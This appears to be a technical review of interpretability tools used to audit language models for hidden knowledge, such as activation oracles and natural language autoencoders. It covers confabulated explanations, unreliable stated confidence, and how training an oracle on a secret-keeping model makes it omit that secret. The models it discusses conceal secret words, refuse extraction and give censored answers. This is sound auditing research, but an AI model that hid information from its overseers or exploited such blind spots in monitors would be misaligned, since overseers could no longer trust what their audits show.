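A copy could inherit beliefs about how models work. Suppose an auditor saves Claude's activations as it adds 36 and 59, and asks an activation oracle how the model is computing the sum. The activations may show clearly that the model is doing addition, and the oracle could then answer that the model is carrying the 1, because it would write that about any addition. Two findings in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* make this plausible. The paper's review of earlier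 work says that descriptions of activations can reflect what the interpreter already knows. Zhang and Turner also found that NLAs with different initializations reconstruct activations about equally well but differ in how plausible their explanations are. The starting weights therefore still affect the explanations after training, although this doesn't show that false beliefs were passed on.

An unrelated model would probably make the same mistake as a copy, because it was trained on much the same human explanations of arithmetic. Starting the interpreter from an earlier checkpoint or another company's model therefore offers little protection against an error that most language models share. Two interpreters could both wrongly report a carried 1.

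A case from Karvonen and colleagues' study of prompt edits shows how hard it is to identify an inherited false explanation. A user asked Gemma-3-27B what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool. When the researchers changed that default, the behavior disappeared. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and an NLA's descriptions of the activations repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. After reading these descriptions, an AI agent wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter, though it had leaned slightly towards the right answer before.

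The NLA may have repeated an explanation that Gemma would give of its own behavior. It may equally have read the activations correctly, because Gemma could well represent xQc as a famous streamer while copying the name from the default. The agent drew the false conclusion about the cause, not the NLA. NLAs rarely name causes. In 479 cases where an edit did change Gemma's behavior, the descriptions the agent read stated the cause explicitly in only 3. An activation oracle is more likely to give a false explanation of causes, because it has to answer when an auditor asks it why.

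A copy could also inherit habits of self-description, such as leaving out certain influences or sounding equally sure of everything. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, found a similar problem in four oracles built from Qwen and Gemma models. The oracles had to name secret words, as in the Taboo experiments, and the researchers compared ways of estimating whether an answer was right. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal for any of the four. Sampling twenty answers and checking how far they agreed worked much better. The experiment didn't test whether the original models were equally bad at stating their confidence, so the fault could have come from the oracle training.

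Such habits matter most for an introspection adapter, because the suspect model writes the report itself.

Finally, a copy could inherit gaps between what the model represents and what it can put into words. Bersia and Gaintseva use the term "AO-verbalizability" for an oracle's ability to turn represented information into the intended answer. They measure it separately from whether a probe can decode the information, because an oracle may give the right word some probability, or name a close associate, without ever producing the word itself. In the addition case, one part of the computation handles "something near 36 plus something near 60". People don't explain sums this way, so the subject model has had little practice describing such a state, and a copy starts with no more. The copy has a blind spot if it leaves the state out of its explanation, and it confabulates if it reports carrying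 the 1 instead.

This may be the easiest inherited problem to reduce, because interpreter training gives the copy practice that the subject model never had. For instance, Li and colleagues' feature descriptions improved with such practice.

### What training on measured outcomes corrects

Another experiment by Li and colleagues tests most directly whether a false self-description survives training. They added a line such as "Hint: A", with the letter chosen at random, to multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU dataset. They recorded the model's answers with and without the hint, then asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what.

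Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change in only 0.4 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions on which its answer often changed. They then trained a copy of Qwen on the measured outcomes, and did the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the table, "has changed" scores the yes-or-no part, "new answer" scores the predicted letter, and "both" requires the whole statement to be correct.

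| Model explaining itself | Has changed (F1) | New answer (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.2 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 73.4 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 45.5 | 36.7 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 58.2 | 24.9 | 18.2 |

Qwen's has-changed score rose from 53.2 to 73.4. The starting figure is puzzling because the score is an average over the "changed" and "unchanged" cases. A model that almost never answers "changed" should score close to zero on the "changed" cases, which would keep its average below 50. The last column avoids this problem, and Qwen's score there more than doubled. Before training, the copy almost always denied that hints affected it, and training on outcomes removed much of that error.

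Llama improved on the yes-or-no question but got worse at predicting the new answer, falling to the level of random guessing. Qwen, trained on Llama's outcomes, got 33.1 percent of Llama's cases fully right, while Llama got 18.2 percent. Li and colleagues report an own-model advantage on this task, meaning that each model explained itself better than it explained the other, but an auditor who wanted to understand Llama would still have done better with Qwen.

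A copy of untrained Qwen seems to inherit a bias towards one reply rather than a belief that hints don't affect it. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its own response to a prompt with a hint and asked, in a different format, whether removing the hint would change the behavior. The untrained model said yes in at least 99 percent of cases, whether or not the hint had mattered. Neither this answer nor its constant denial in the other format reflects a stable belief, and the direction of the bias seems to depend on the wording of the question.

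The same study shows that such a bias can outlast training. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models on prompt edits, without targeting hints, then tested them on moral dilemmas in which the user had stated an opinion. The trained Qwen3-8B said the opinion had mattered in 82 percent of the cases where it had and 9 percent of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B had never said so before training. Afterwards it was better at ranking the cases by how likely the opinion was to have mattered, which shows that it had learned something about its own behavior, but it still reported the opinion's influence in only 11 percent of the cases where there was one.

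The form of the training target matters too. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations, using an AI investigator's reports as the targets. These explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. The reports were based on real experiments, but a model trained to imitate them can learn their confident style more easily than their accuracy.

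A copy therefore plausibly inherits false self-explanations by default, though direct supervision can partly undo this. The standard training recipes for activation oracles and NLAs include no direct supervision about causes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training these tools on their measured outcomes, which would give an interpreter the kind of correction that Qwen received.

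## Answers that do not come from the activations

An oracle that explains how the subject added 36 and 59 by describing a carried 1 might give the same explanation without any injected activations. An interpreter can draw on facts and associations stored in its own weights and on clues in the wording of the question. It can also often work out what text the subject was reading, which the auditor already has. Any of these can lead to a correct answer, so a high score doesn't by itself show that an interpreter is reading what the subject computes.

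### Tests that an interpreter can pass from the text

In several early tests, interpreters had to state simple facts. For example, the subject reads a passage that mentions the United States, and the interpreter receives the activations and has to name the country's currency. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) repeated such tests on six kinds of fact. They used two copies of the subject as interpreters, an untrained one using PatchScopes and one trained on the LatentQA dataset. They also gave an ordinary copy the passage and the question as text, with no activations.

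With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the subject, the trained interpreter averaged 64 percent correct, PatchScopes 38 percent, and the copy that only read the text 64 percent. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, they averaged 61, 27 and 68 percent, respectively.

The activations gave no advantage overall, but this doesn't prove that the interpreters failed to read them. Both copies already know that the United States uses the dollar, so the test can show whether the activations still identify the passage but not whether the interpreter learned anything about what the subject knows.

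### Text inversion

An interpreter can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from the reconstruction, as any reader of that text could. Researchers call this *text inversion*. To test how well it works, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate Llama on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from the subject model's activations. Given the activations for every token, it could reproduce phrases such as "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" word for word. An ordinary Llama that saw only the recovered texts averaged 64 percent on the fact questions, compared with 61 percent for the trained interpreter reading the same layer.

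A single activation contains less information. When a smaller model reconstructed the same phrase from one activation, it produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". It kept the year and the idea of a new stadium, but named a more famous one. An interpreter that relies on text inversion can therefore confabulate details even when it reads the activation.

Activation oracles get a lot of practice at producing answers that do not come from the activations, because most of their training consists of text prediction. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) may do something similar. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that the publicly released NLAs mostly summarize the subject model's input.

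*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text inversion an explicit step. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate question-answering model, which receives no further training, answers from that text. An auditor can then read the text behind the answer. But this design is poorly suited to finding a secret that the source text doesn't mention.

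### Whose knowledge the answer reflects

To separate the interpreter's knowledge from the subject's, Millicent Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. In the original version, these facts fit the person's name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In a shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama subject on thousands of biographies and interviews containing the shuffled facts and collected its activations on "My name is Mohammad Aziz". They then asked an interpreter that had not been trained on those texts questions about the person.

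The table shows how often the trained interpreter's answers matched the shuffled facts the subject had learned and how often they matched the original, stereotypical ones.

| Attribute | Matches the subject's training (%) | Matches the stereotype (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 3 | 94 |
| Food | 3 | 17 |
| Drink | 0 | 3 |
| Music | 6 | 49 |
| Sport | 8 | 36 |
| Board game | 1 | 42 |

Millicent Li and colleagues conclude that the interpreter answered from its own knowledge. It probably recovered the name from the activation and supplied the most likely country for it. But the subject started as an ordinary Llama and may have kept its old association between the name and Pakistan. The interpreter could then have read that association from the subject instead of the one added by fine-tuning.

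A reversed experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained the interpreter on facts about people with made-up names from made-up countries, and left the subject as an ordinary Llama with no information about them. A faithful interpreter would have had nothing to report, but the trained interpreter gave the "right" answer in 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so chance explains some of the correct answers, but probably not the higher scores.

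When only the subject had learned about people from made-up countries, the interpreter scored zero on all six attributes. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the subject may not have been representing the facts while it processed "My name is" and a name. The subject could recall between 50 and 92 percent of the facts when prompted for them, but in a related test, a linear probe recovered only 18 to 38 percent of such facts from the activations.

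Other experiments show that interpreters do read some information that is in neither the text nor their own weights. Karvonen and colleagues report that their activation oracles recovered some biographical facts that fine-tuning had added to a subject. The Taboo game provides clearer evidence. Torrielli and colleagues point out that without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for all twenty secret words, so it could be right at most 5 percent of the time. Their four oracles named the word in 22 to 43 percent of cases.

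*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers applied verbalizers, unchanged, to Taboo versions of the models the verbalizers were trained on. At positions where the text was identical for every secret word, and so couldn't have revealed it, the verbalizers named the right word 12 to 25 percent of the time.

### Three tasks that the text cannot solve

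In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested whether oracles also read deeper information in ordinary models that have no implanted secret. They gave the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3-32B three tasks where recovering the nearby text wouldn't help.

In the arithmetic task, Qwen had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number before Qwen wrote it. The oracle kept answering "the number 10" or "value of 12", whether the true answer was −8,369 or 138. The researchers didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's other likely answers, so it may have had more information than its replies showed.

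The next task tested whether the oracle could detect rationalization. The researchers found about 200 ethical dilemmas where Qwen reliably changed its answer if the user stated a preference. Its reasoning then defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell which responses the user had influenced, from ten with a stated preference and ten without. It had an AUROC of 0.60 when given activations from the whole response, and showed little signal at most other positions. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so this figure is probably too high.

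The third task used 25 pairs of puzzles, each with one complete puzzle and one missing a key fact. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its floor area. The researchers took neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" from Qwen's work on the complete puzzle and inserted them into its work on the incomplete one. This made the words at the probed positions identical, although Qwen's internal state should have differed between the two puzzles. The oracle reported missing information for 59 percent of the phrases in the complete puzzles and 57 percent in the incomplete ones. It gave the same verdict in both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it almost never identified the missing fact.

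The question also influenced the oracle's answers in this task. When asked whether the model was missing any information, the oracle usually said yes, even if nothing was missing. It is less clear from this result what the oracle can read, because a few neutral words may carry little information about whether the puzzle was complete.

These are small tests of one generation of oracles, and later work disputes the rationalization result. Bauer and colleagues attribute it largely to scoring. Oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which hides differences in the probability they give to "Yes". On a similar task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50 percent but an AUROC of 0.83. This explanation doesn't fully fit, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC, which avoids the problem unless it is calculated from the yes-or-no answers alone. A newer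 oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reached 0.829 on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But GLM-5.3 scored about the same on that paper's questions about an assistant's conduct by reading only the transcripts, so a high score on those questions doesn't require reading activations.

Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to stop and reconsider its reasoning. It gave a correct and specific reason in about 10 percent of 2,300 cases. The share fell to about 5 percent after they removed the cases that another model could solve from the preceding text. In 15 other cases, they edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would reconsider for a different reason, but kept the probed words the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of them, each time by repeating a keyword from just before the probed words.

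Many of the oracle's other replies were too vague to check. A judge model rated 49 percent of its replies about Qwen's reasoning as generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". More specific replies could be completely wrong. On a problem about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

The oracle did better when the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to Qwen's activations, which left its text almost unchanged. The oracle's answer mentioned "the mysteries of the sea", while a model that read only the text did not detect the change. The oracle's answer did come from the activations, but this may have been an easy case because its training examples included assistants told to act like pirates.

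### Censored topics in Qwen

Qwen3 refuses to discuss some topics that the Chinese government censors, or gives false answers about them, although it has learned the facts. This looks like an ideal use for an oracle, because an auditor could collect Qwen3's activations during a censored answer and ask the oracle what facts Qwen3 is withholding. Jakkli and colleagues tried this with prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs.

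The oracle always distinguished these prompts from harmless ones. But it is a fine-tuned Qwen, so it has the same knowledge of these events as the model it interprets. If an auditor asks whether that model is hiding information about organ harvesting and the oracle answers yes, the answer may come from the activations or only from the oracle recognizing the topic in the question.

The researchers therefore ran the oracle again without any activations and gave the transcript to an ordinary Qwen model. The table shows how often each detected the censorship.

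| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations made it worse, but they give no sign that activations helped. How strongly correct answers point to reading depends on the ratio

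$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{activations})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no activations})}$$

In the Taboo experiments, this ratio was at least 4 for every oracle, because an oracle without activations could rarely be right. Here it was about 0.7. The workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

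The oracle also discussed the censored facts more readily than one would expect from a copy of Qwen. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that its training on varied questions, some about hidden information, partly undid the censorship. This could help an auditor who only wants to know what Qwen knows, but it doesn't show what Qwen was representing when it gave its censored answer.

### Solutions that the subject never worked out

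If an oracle can recover a math problem from the activations, it can also solve the problem itself. In July 2026, researchers tested whether interpreters can report the reasoning a model does silently before it writes an answer. They used about 900 school competition problems and made the models answer immediately.

When an oracle for Qwen3-8B received the activations from a problem's text, it could reliably write a neat solution that ended in the right answer. It seemed to do this just as often when Qwen got the problem badly wrong. In those cases, the solution can't be an accurate report of how Qwen reached its answer. Although the oracle shared Qwen's weights, it had the advantage of writing out the steps, while Qwen had to answer at once.

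When the researchers also withheld the activations taken from the problem text, the oracle sometimes solved a different problem. One question asked how long a bucket holding 10 gallons would take to empty if it lost 2 gallons every 10 minutes. The oracle described the time needed to fill 4 liters at 2 liters per 10 minutes. Another question asked how many teams of eight would be needed for 128 students, and the oracle divided 32 people into four groups. AI graders gave this solution the top mark for coherence.

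The same study tested NLAs on three other models. On the easier problems, the NLA for Gemma 3 27B described something like a chain of reasoning before 16 percent of Gemma's correct answers, but before only 1 of its 78 wrong ones. This could be because the NLA detected real reasoning, or because a path to a correct answer is easier to invent than a path to a wrong one. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fake descriptions from the problem statements alone. The activation could be reconstructed as accurately from the best of ten fakes as from the real description, but usually not from a single fake.

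### Stated confidence and correctness

An oracle's stated confidence is no guide to whether its answer is right, so an auditor can't use it to identify and discount guesses. Torrielli and colleagues collected 6,000 samples for each method and oracle in the Taboo game. The AUROC columns show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with confidence measured first as a stated number from 0 to 100 and then as agreement among twenty answers. The last column gives the oracles' accuracy when they chose from a list of the twenty possible words.

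| Oracle | Correct in own words (%) | AUROC of stated number | AUROC of agreement | Correct from list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 65 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 55 |

Gemma-2-9B's oracle stated a confidence of 100 almost every time, and the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. To measure *calibration*, or how well confidence matches accuracy, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

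$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. For stated numbers, this error ranged from 0.56 to 0.78, so the typical gap was more than 50 percentage points. For agreement, at the default sampling setting, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.18.

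The oracles carry some information about their own uncertainty. When the researchers replaced the number with five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and looked at the probability of "very high", the AUROC rose to between 0.64 and 0.81. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that oracles state high confidence because they keep the habits of the chat models they come from.

The list of twenty candidate words also helped, because almost all the oracles' wrong answers without it named none of the candidates. They often wrote "secret" or "password" instead, sometimes copying a word from the question. With the list, they found the right word in a third to a half of these cases. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list.

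Bauer and colleagues filter answers by agreement between samples, which requires no list. Their oracle was right 47 percent of the time on the Taboo game. Keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94 percent but left only 19 percent of the cases.

These results may not carry over to questions that an interpreter can answer from its own knowledge. In the Taboo game, an interpreter's own knowledge gives it no reason to prefer "tree" to "moon", so its guesses will often vary between samples. But an interpreter that associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan could answer "Pakistan" twenty times in a row, even if the subject has learned that Aziz comes from France. The auditor could then mistake agreement caused by the interpreter's own strong association for a clear reading of the activations.

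### Why a copy's errors are harder to notice

An interpreter built from an unrelated model also guesses, but its mistakes can be more obvious. Millicent Li and colleagues had Ministral and a copy of Llama each interpret Llama's activations for a text about paella in the Balearic Islands. The expected country of origin was Spain. The copy answered "the Balearic Islands", which doesn't name the country but fits the text, while Ministral answered "Japan". The researchers chose this example to illustrate failures, but Ministral also did badly overall. It scored between 0 and 20 percent on the six kinds of fact, while the copy scored between 41 and 84 percent. Training an unrelated interpreter better to translate activations could make its errors less obvious.

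Shared knowledge creates a more lasting problem. If a copy ignores the activations and reports what it would think itself, its report will often match what the subject thinks, including the subject's mistakes. An auditor who checks the report against the subject's behavior will then find no conflict. Copies did this in the activation patching experiment, often predicting their own outcomes without the inserted vector. An unrelated model's guesses would conflict with the subject's behavior more often, so the auditor would have more chances to notice that something was wrong. This advantage disappears for errors that most models share, such as the carried 1.

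The checkpoint a copy starts from determines where its guesses fail. An interpreter started from an earlier checkpoint will guess well about everything that later training left unchanged. It will guess wrong mainly about what that training changed, which is usually what the auditor wants to find. Its accuracy on ordinary questions could therefore give the auditor false confidence in its answers about a hidden trait.

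An interpreter initialized from the suspect checkpoint may already have the secret in its weights, as the NLA in Anthropic's auditing test did. That could help an auditor who only needs to learn the secret. But a correct guess is no evidence of whether the subject was using the secret while it wrote a particular answer.

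## How training on a secretive model can teach an interpreter to omit the secret

An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might train an activation oracle on that model's activations so that the oracle learns to read that model, but this can backfire. Bersia and Gaintseva reported in July 2026 that each oracle became especially bad at naming the word its training model was hiding.

### Twenty models with a secret word

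The conversations used to train a Taboo model never contain its secret word, so the model has to infer the word from hints. For the first Taboo models, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had another model write short conversations in which an assistant gives hints and a user asks for more or guesses wrong (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). In the "smile" model, the word had a high probability in the later layers, often at small words such as "a" or "the", although the model didn't write it.

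Bersia and Gaintseva adapted this recipe to Qwen3-8B with five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"). For each word they trained a cooperative model, which gives clues without saying the word, and a strict model, which also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. They trained each kind once on secret-keeping data alone and once on an equal mix of secret-keeping data and ordinary conversations, which gave them 20 subject models. The cooperative models trained only on secret-keeping data wrote their secret word in at most 2.3 percent of replies to any type of prompt. The strict models refused direct demands for the word at least 90 percent of the time.

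The researchers then trained oracles with the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. All the oracles learned from the same texts, questions and answers, but the activations for those texts came from different models. There were three kinds of reading to compare:

- An *ordinary oracle* trained on the activations of the original Qwen3-8B.
- A *same-word oracle* trained on a model with the same secret as the one it reads, such as the "leaf" oracle reading a "leaf" model.
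- An *other-word oracle* trained on a model with a different secret, such as the "moon" oracle reading a "leaf" model.

### How often each oracle named the word

To test the oracles, Bersia and Gaintseva saved the subject's activations from layer 18, the middle of the model, for every token of a reply. They then asked each oracle for the secret word. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained it, averaged over the five secret words, for cooperative subjects without ordinary data.

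| What the subject was doing | Ordinary oracle | Other-word oracles | Same-word oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Thinking about the word without saying it | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68 | 4 | under 1 |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper presents 94, 71 and 35 percent as averages over all these situations, but its detailed results match those figures only for hints. The averages over the first four rows are 80, 44 and 18 percent. The order is the same, but the ordinary oracle is less reliable than the headline figure suggests.

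Training on a Taboo model evidently made the oracles worse at naming any secret word, and worse still at naming the one from their own training. For hints, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points in general and by another 36 for the oracle's own word. For neutral replies such as "I understand", nearly all the loss was general, because the accuracy of oracles trained on other words was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

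Hints are the easiest case because their text can reveal the word. When Cywiński and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B hints from their Taboo models, it guessed the word 54.5 percent of the time without any activations. An oracle could do the same by reconstructing the hint. But the neutral replies had identical text for every secret, and the ordinary oracle still named the word in 68 percent of those cases, so it must have used something beyond the reply's text.

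The same-word oracles often came close to the right answer. A judge model that also accepted close associates, such as "tree" for "leaf", marked them correct on 51 percent of hints, compared with 86 percent for other-word oracles and 99 percent for the ordinary one. At the point in the answer where the oracle names a word, three of the five words ("book", "flag" and "moon") were typically its second choice, so they were only narrowly omitted. "Wave" was typically seventh and "leaf" twenty-fourth.

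An oracle's confidence is an unreliable warning sign. Bersia and Gaintseva measured entropy, which is low when an oracle puts nearly all its probability on one word. With hints from cooperative models, average entropy was 1.9 for the ordinary oracle and 3.1 for the same-word oracles, so the same-word oracles were less certain. When strict models responded to a demand for the word, entropy was 5.7 for the ordinary oracle and 0.2 for the same-word oracles. None of the oracles named the word in that case, but only the ordinary oracle's output reflected uncertainty.

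### The omission follows the oracle

For each of the five words, the same-word oracle did worse on hints than all four other-word oracles did on the same Taboo model, so its lower accuracy is not simply due to some models being harder to read. With the "leaf" model, for example, the "leaf" oracle was right 14 percent of the time, and the others between 31 and 67 percent.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a subject that hides both "leaf" and "moon". The table gives the average probability that each oracle assigned to the two words when this subject gave hints.

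| Oracle | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on the "leaf" model | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on the "moon" model | 0.069 | 0.143 |

The "moon" oracle gave "moon" a probability of 0.143 and "leaf" 0.069, which contradicts the paper's claim that each trained oracle gives its own word a lower probability than the other word. Comparing the two words within one oracle is misleading because "moon" was easier for all three oracles to name. Comparing the oracles on the same word supports the conclusion that the omission depends on the oracle's training and doesn't spread to everything the subject hides. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" less than a fifth of the ordinary oracle's probability, while the "moon" oracle gave it slightly more than the ordinary oracle did. For "moon", the probability dropped more in the "moon" oracle than in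 the "leaf" oracle.

### Where the word gets lost

To find where inside the oracle the word disappears, Bersia and Gaintseva used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final step to a vector from an earlier layer and so shows which tokens that vector favours. At each layer $\ell$ they compared the secret word's rank in a fine-tuned oracle with its rank in the ordinary one:

$$\Delta_\ell = \log_{10}\frac{\text{rank}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\ell)}{\text{rank}_{\text{ordinary}}(\ell)}$$

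A $\Delta$ of 1 means the word ranks ten times lower in the fine-tuned oracle than in the ordinary one. The difference was small in the early layers and grew sharply in the late ones. At layer 33 of 36, with hints from the "leaf" model, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 in the ordinary oracle, 68 in the "moon" oracle and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle, out of about 152,000 tokens. That makes $\Delta$ about 1.4 for the "moon" oracle and 3.5 for the "leaf" oracle.

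A linear probe on the same layer of the "leaf" oracle identified which of the five secrets the subject was hiding with 93 percent accuracy, about the same as in the ordinary oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle still represents the word but fails to output it.

The probe is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it read the vectors the oracle computed for the tokens of its own answer. If the "leaf" oracle regularly answers "tree" when it reads a "leaf" model, the probe can learn that "tree" indicates a "leaf" model. The probe's training and test examples also came from the same ten subjects, so it could have learned to recognize each subject by some other trait. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this second problem for similar probes on the subjects themselves. When the subjects answered unrelated questions, the probe on the "leaf" oracle still identified the secret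 67 percent of the time, although no oracle ever named it there. So the oracle distinguishes the five subjects internally, but the probe doesn't establish that the oracle represents the word "leaf".

Better evidence comes from switching off the oracle's adapter in some layers, so that those layers run as ordinary Qwen3-8B. Bersia and Gaintseva did this six layers at a time and measured the probability of the secret word on hints. Removing the adapter from layers 18 to 23 usually raised that probability most.

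| Secret word | Same-word oracle | Same-word oracle, layers 18–23 removed | Ordinary oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| flag | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| leaf | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| moon | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| wave | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The word's probability rose in every case, and for "flag" and "moon" it came close to the ordinary oracle's level. This suggests that the information did reach the oracle. For "book", removing layers 12 to 17 worked slightly better. Removing the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero, presumably because the oracle needs them to read activations.

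The first two columns of figures come from only 20 hints per word. The researchers also ran no control in which they removed the same layers from an other-word oracle. Removing those layers may make any oracle more likely to name a secret, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the blind spot.

It is also unclear where the subject's vectors entered the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva say in their appendix that they added the vectors at layer 18, but the recipe they followed adds them after the second layer. If the appendix is right, layers 18 to 23 were the first to process the vectors, and the fault could be in how the oracle reads the vectors. The probe's high accuracy in earlier layers would then have come entirely from the words of the oracle's answer.

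### Ordinary weights, secretive activations

The appendix to Bersia and Gaintseva's paper confirms that every oracle is an adapter on the original Qwen3-8B, so the "leaf" oracle did not begin as the model that hides "leaf". Their September 2026 post likewise describes the risky step as training an oracle on the suspect's activations. The paper's main text is less clear because it describes an oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the subject model.

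The "leaf" oracle therefore acquired its blind spot by learning to interpret activations in which something about "leaf" was nearly always present. It never contained the weights that make the "leaf" model secretive. Its training answers were also the same as every other oracle's, so it didn't learn to withhold the word by imitating that model's replies.

An interpreter's starting weights and the model whose activations it trains on are separate choices. Karvonen and colleagues used the original model for both, and their oracles could read secrets in later fine-tuned versions. Bersia and Gaintseva kept the original weights and changed only the source of the activations, which was enough to cause an omission. They didn't train an oracle that starts from a secretive model's weights, so it is unknown from their experiment whether an interpreter can also inherit a tendency to withhold secrets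 through its weights, or whether the two effects would add up. An auditor who starts from an earlier checkpoint to avoid inherited secrecy can still teach the interpreter to omit the secret by training it on the suspect model's activations.

### Why a constant signal could become invisible

Bersia and Gaintseva roughly locate the blind spot but don't determine its cause. A plausible cause is that the oracle learns to treat the secret as background. Most of its training answers depend on the text the subject is reading, and a signal that is present for every text doesn't help predict those answers.

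A simplified model shows how this could happen. Let $t$ be how much a text is about leaves, and let $s$ be the strength of the "leaf" signal in the activations. In the original Qwen, the signal follows the text, so $s = t$. In the "leaf" model, fine-tuning adds a constant amount $c$ to every text:

$$s = t + c$$

To answer its training questions, the oracle has to estimate $t$. An oracle trained on the original model learns to use $s$ directly, while one trained on the "leaf" model learns to use $s - c$, because subtracting $c$ improves its answers in training. When both read the "leaf" model on a text unrelated to leaves, $t = 0$. The first oracle gets $c$ and answers "leaf", while the second gets zero and omits the secret, answering something else.

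This would explain why the "leaf" oracle can still name "moon", since it has learned to subtract only the "leaf" signal. It would also explain why same-word oracles do best on hints, if giving a hint raises the signal above its usual level. The general loss could have a similar cause, since all Taboo models play the same guessing game and an oracle trained on one may learn to ignore signs of the game itself. To test this, researchers could train an oracle on a version of Qwen with some other narrow habit and no secret.

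Independent evidence suggests that Taboo models carry such a constant signal. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on random web text and averaged the differences between their activations. These differences revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even on the first few tokens. Six of the 33 models they tested were Taboo models.

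Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training example concerns the same topic, a model can reduce its errors by representing that topic all the time. They tested this on three models with implanted false beliefs by replacing the activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original model. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, even with only one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data.

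If a constant signal causes the blind spot, weaker traces should produce smaller blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva don't make this comparison, but their detailed results allow a rough check. They measured the average difference between each Taboo model and the original Qwen on unrelated prompts, then used the logit lens to rank the secret word in that difference. A low number means a clear trace, and a mismatched word would rank around 75,000. The table gives the median rank over the five words beside the oracles' accuracy on hints.

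| Subjects | Rank of the secret in the trace | Other-word oracles (%) | Same-word oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, secret-keeping data only | 734 | 71 | 35 |
| Cooperative, half ordinary data | 37,600 | 73 | 66 |
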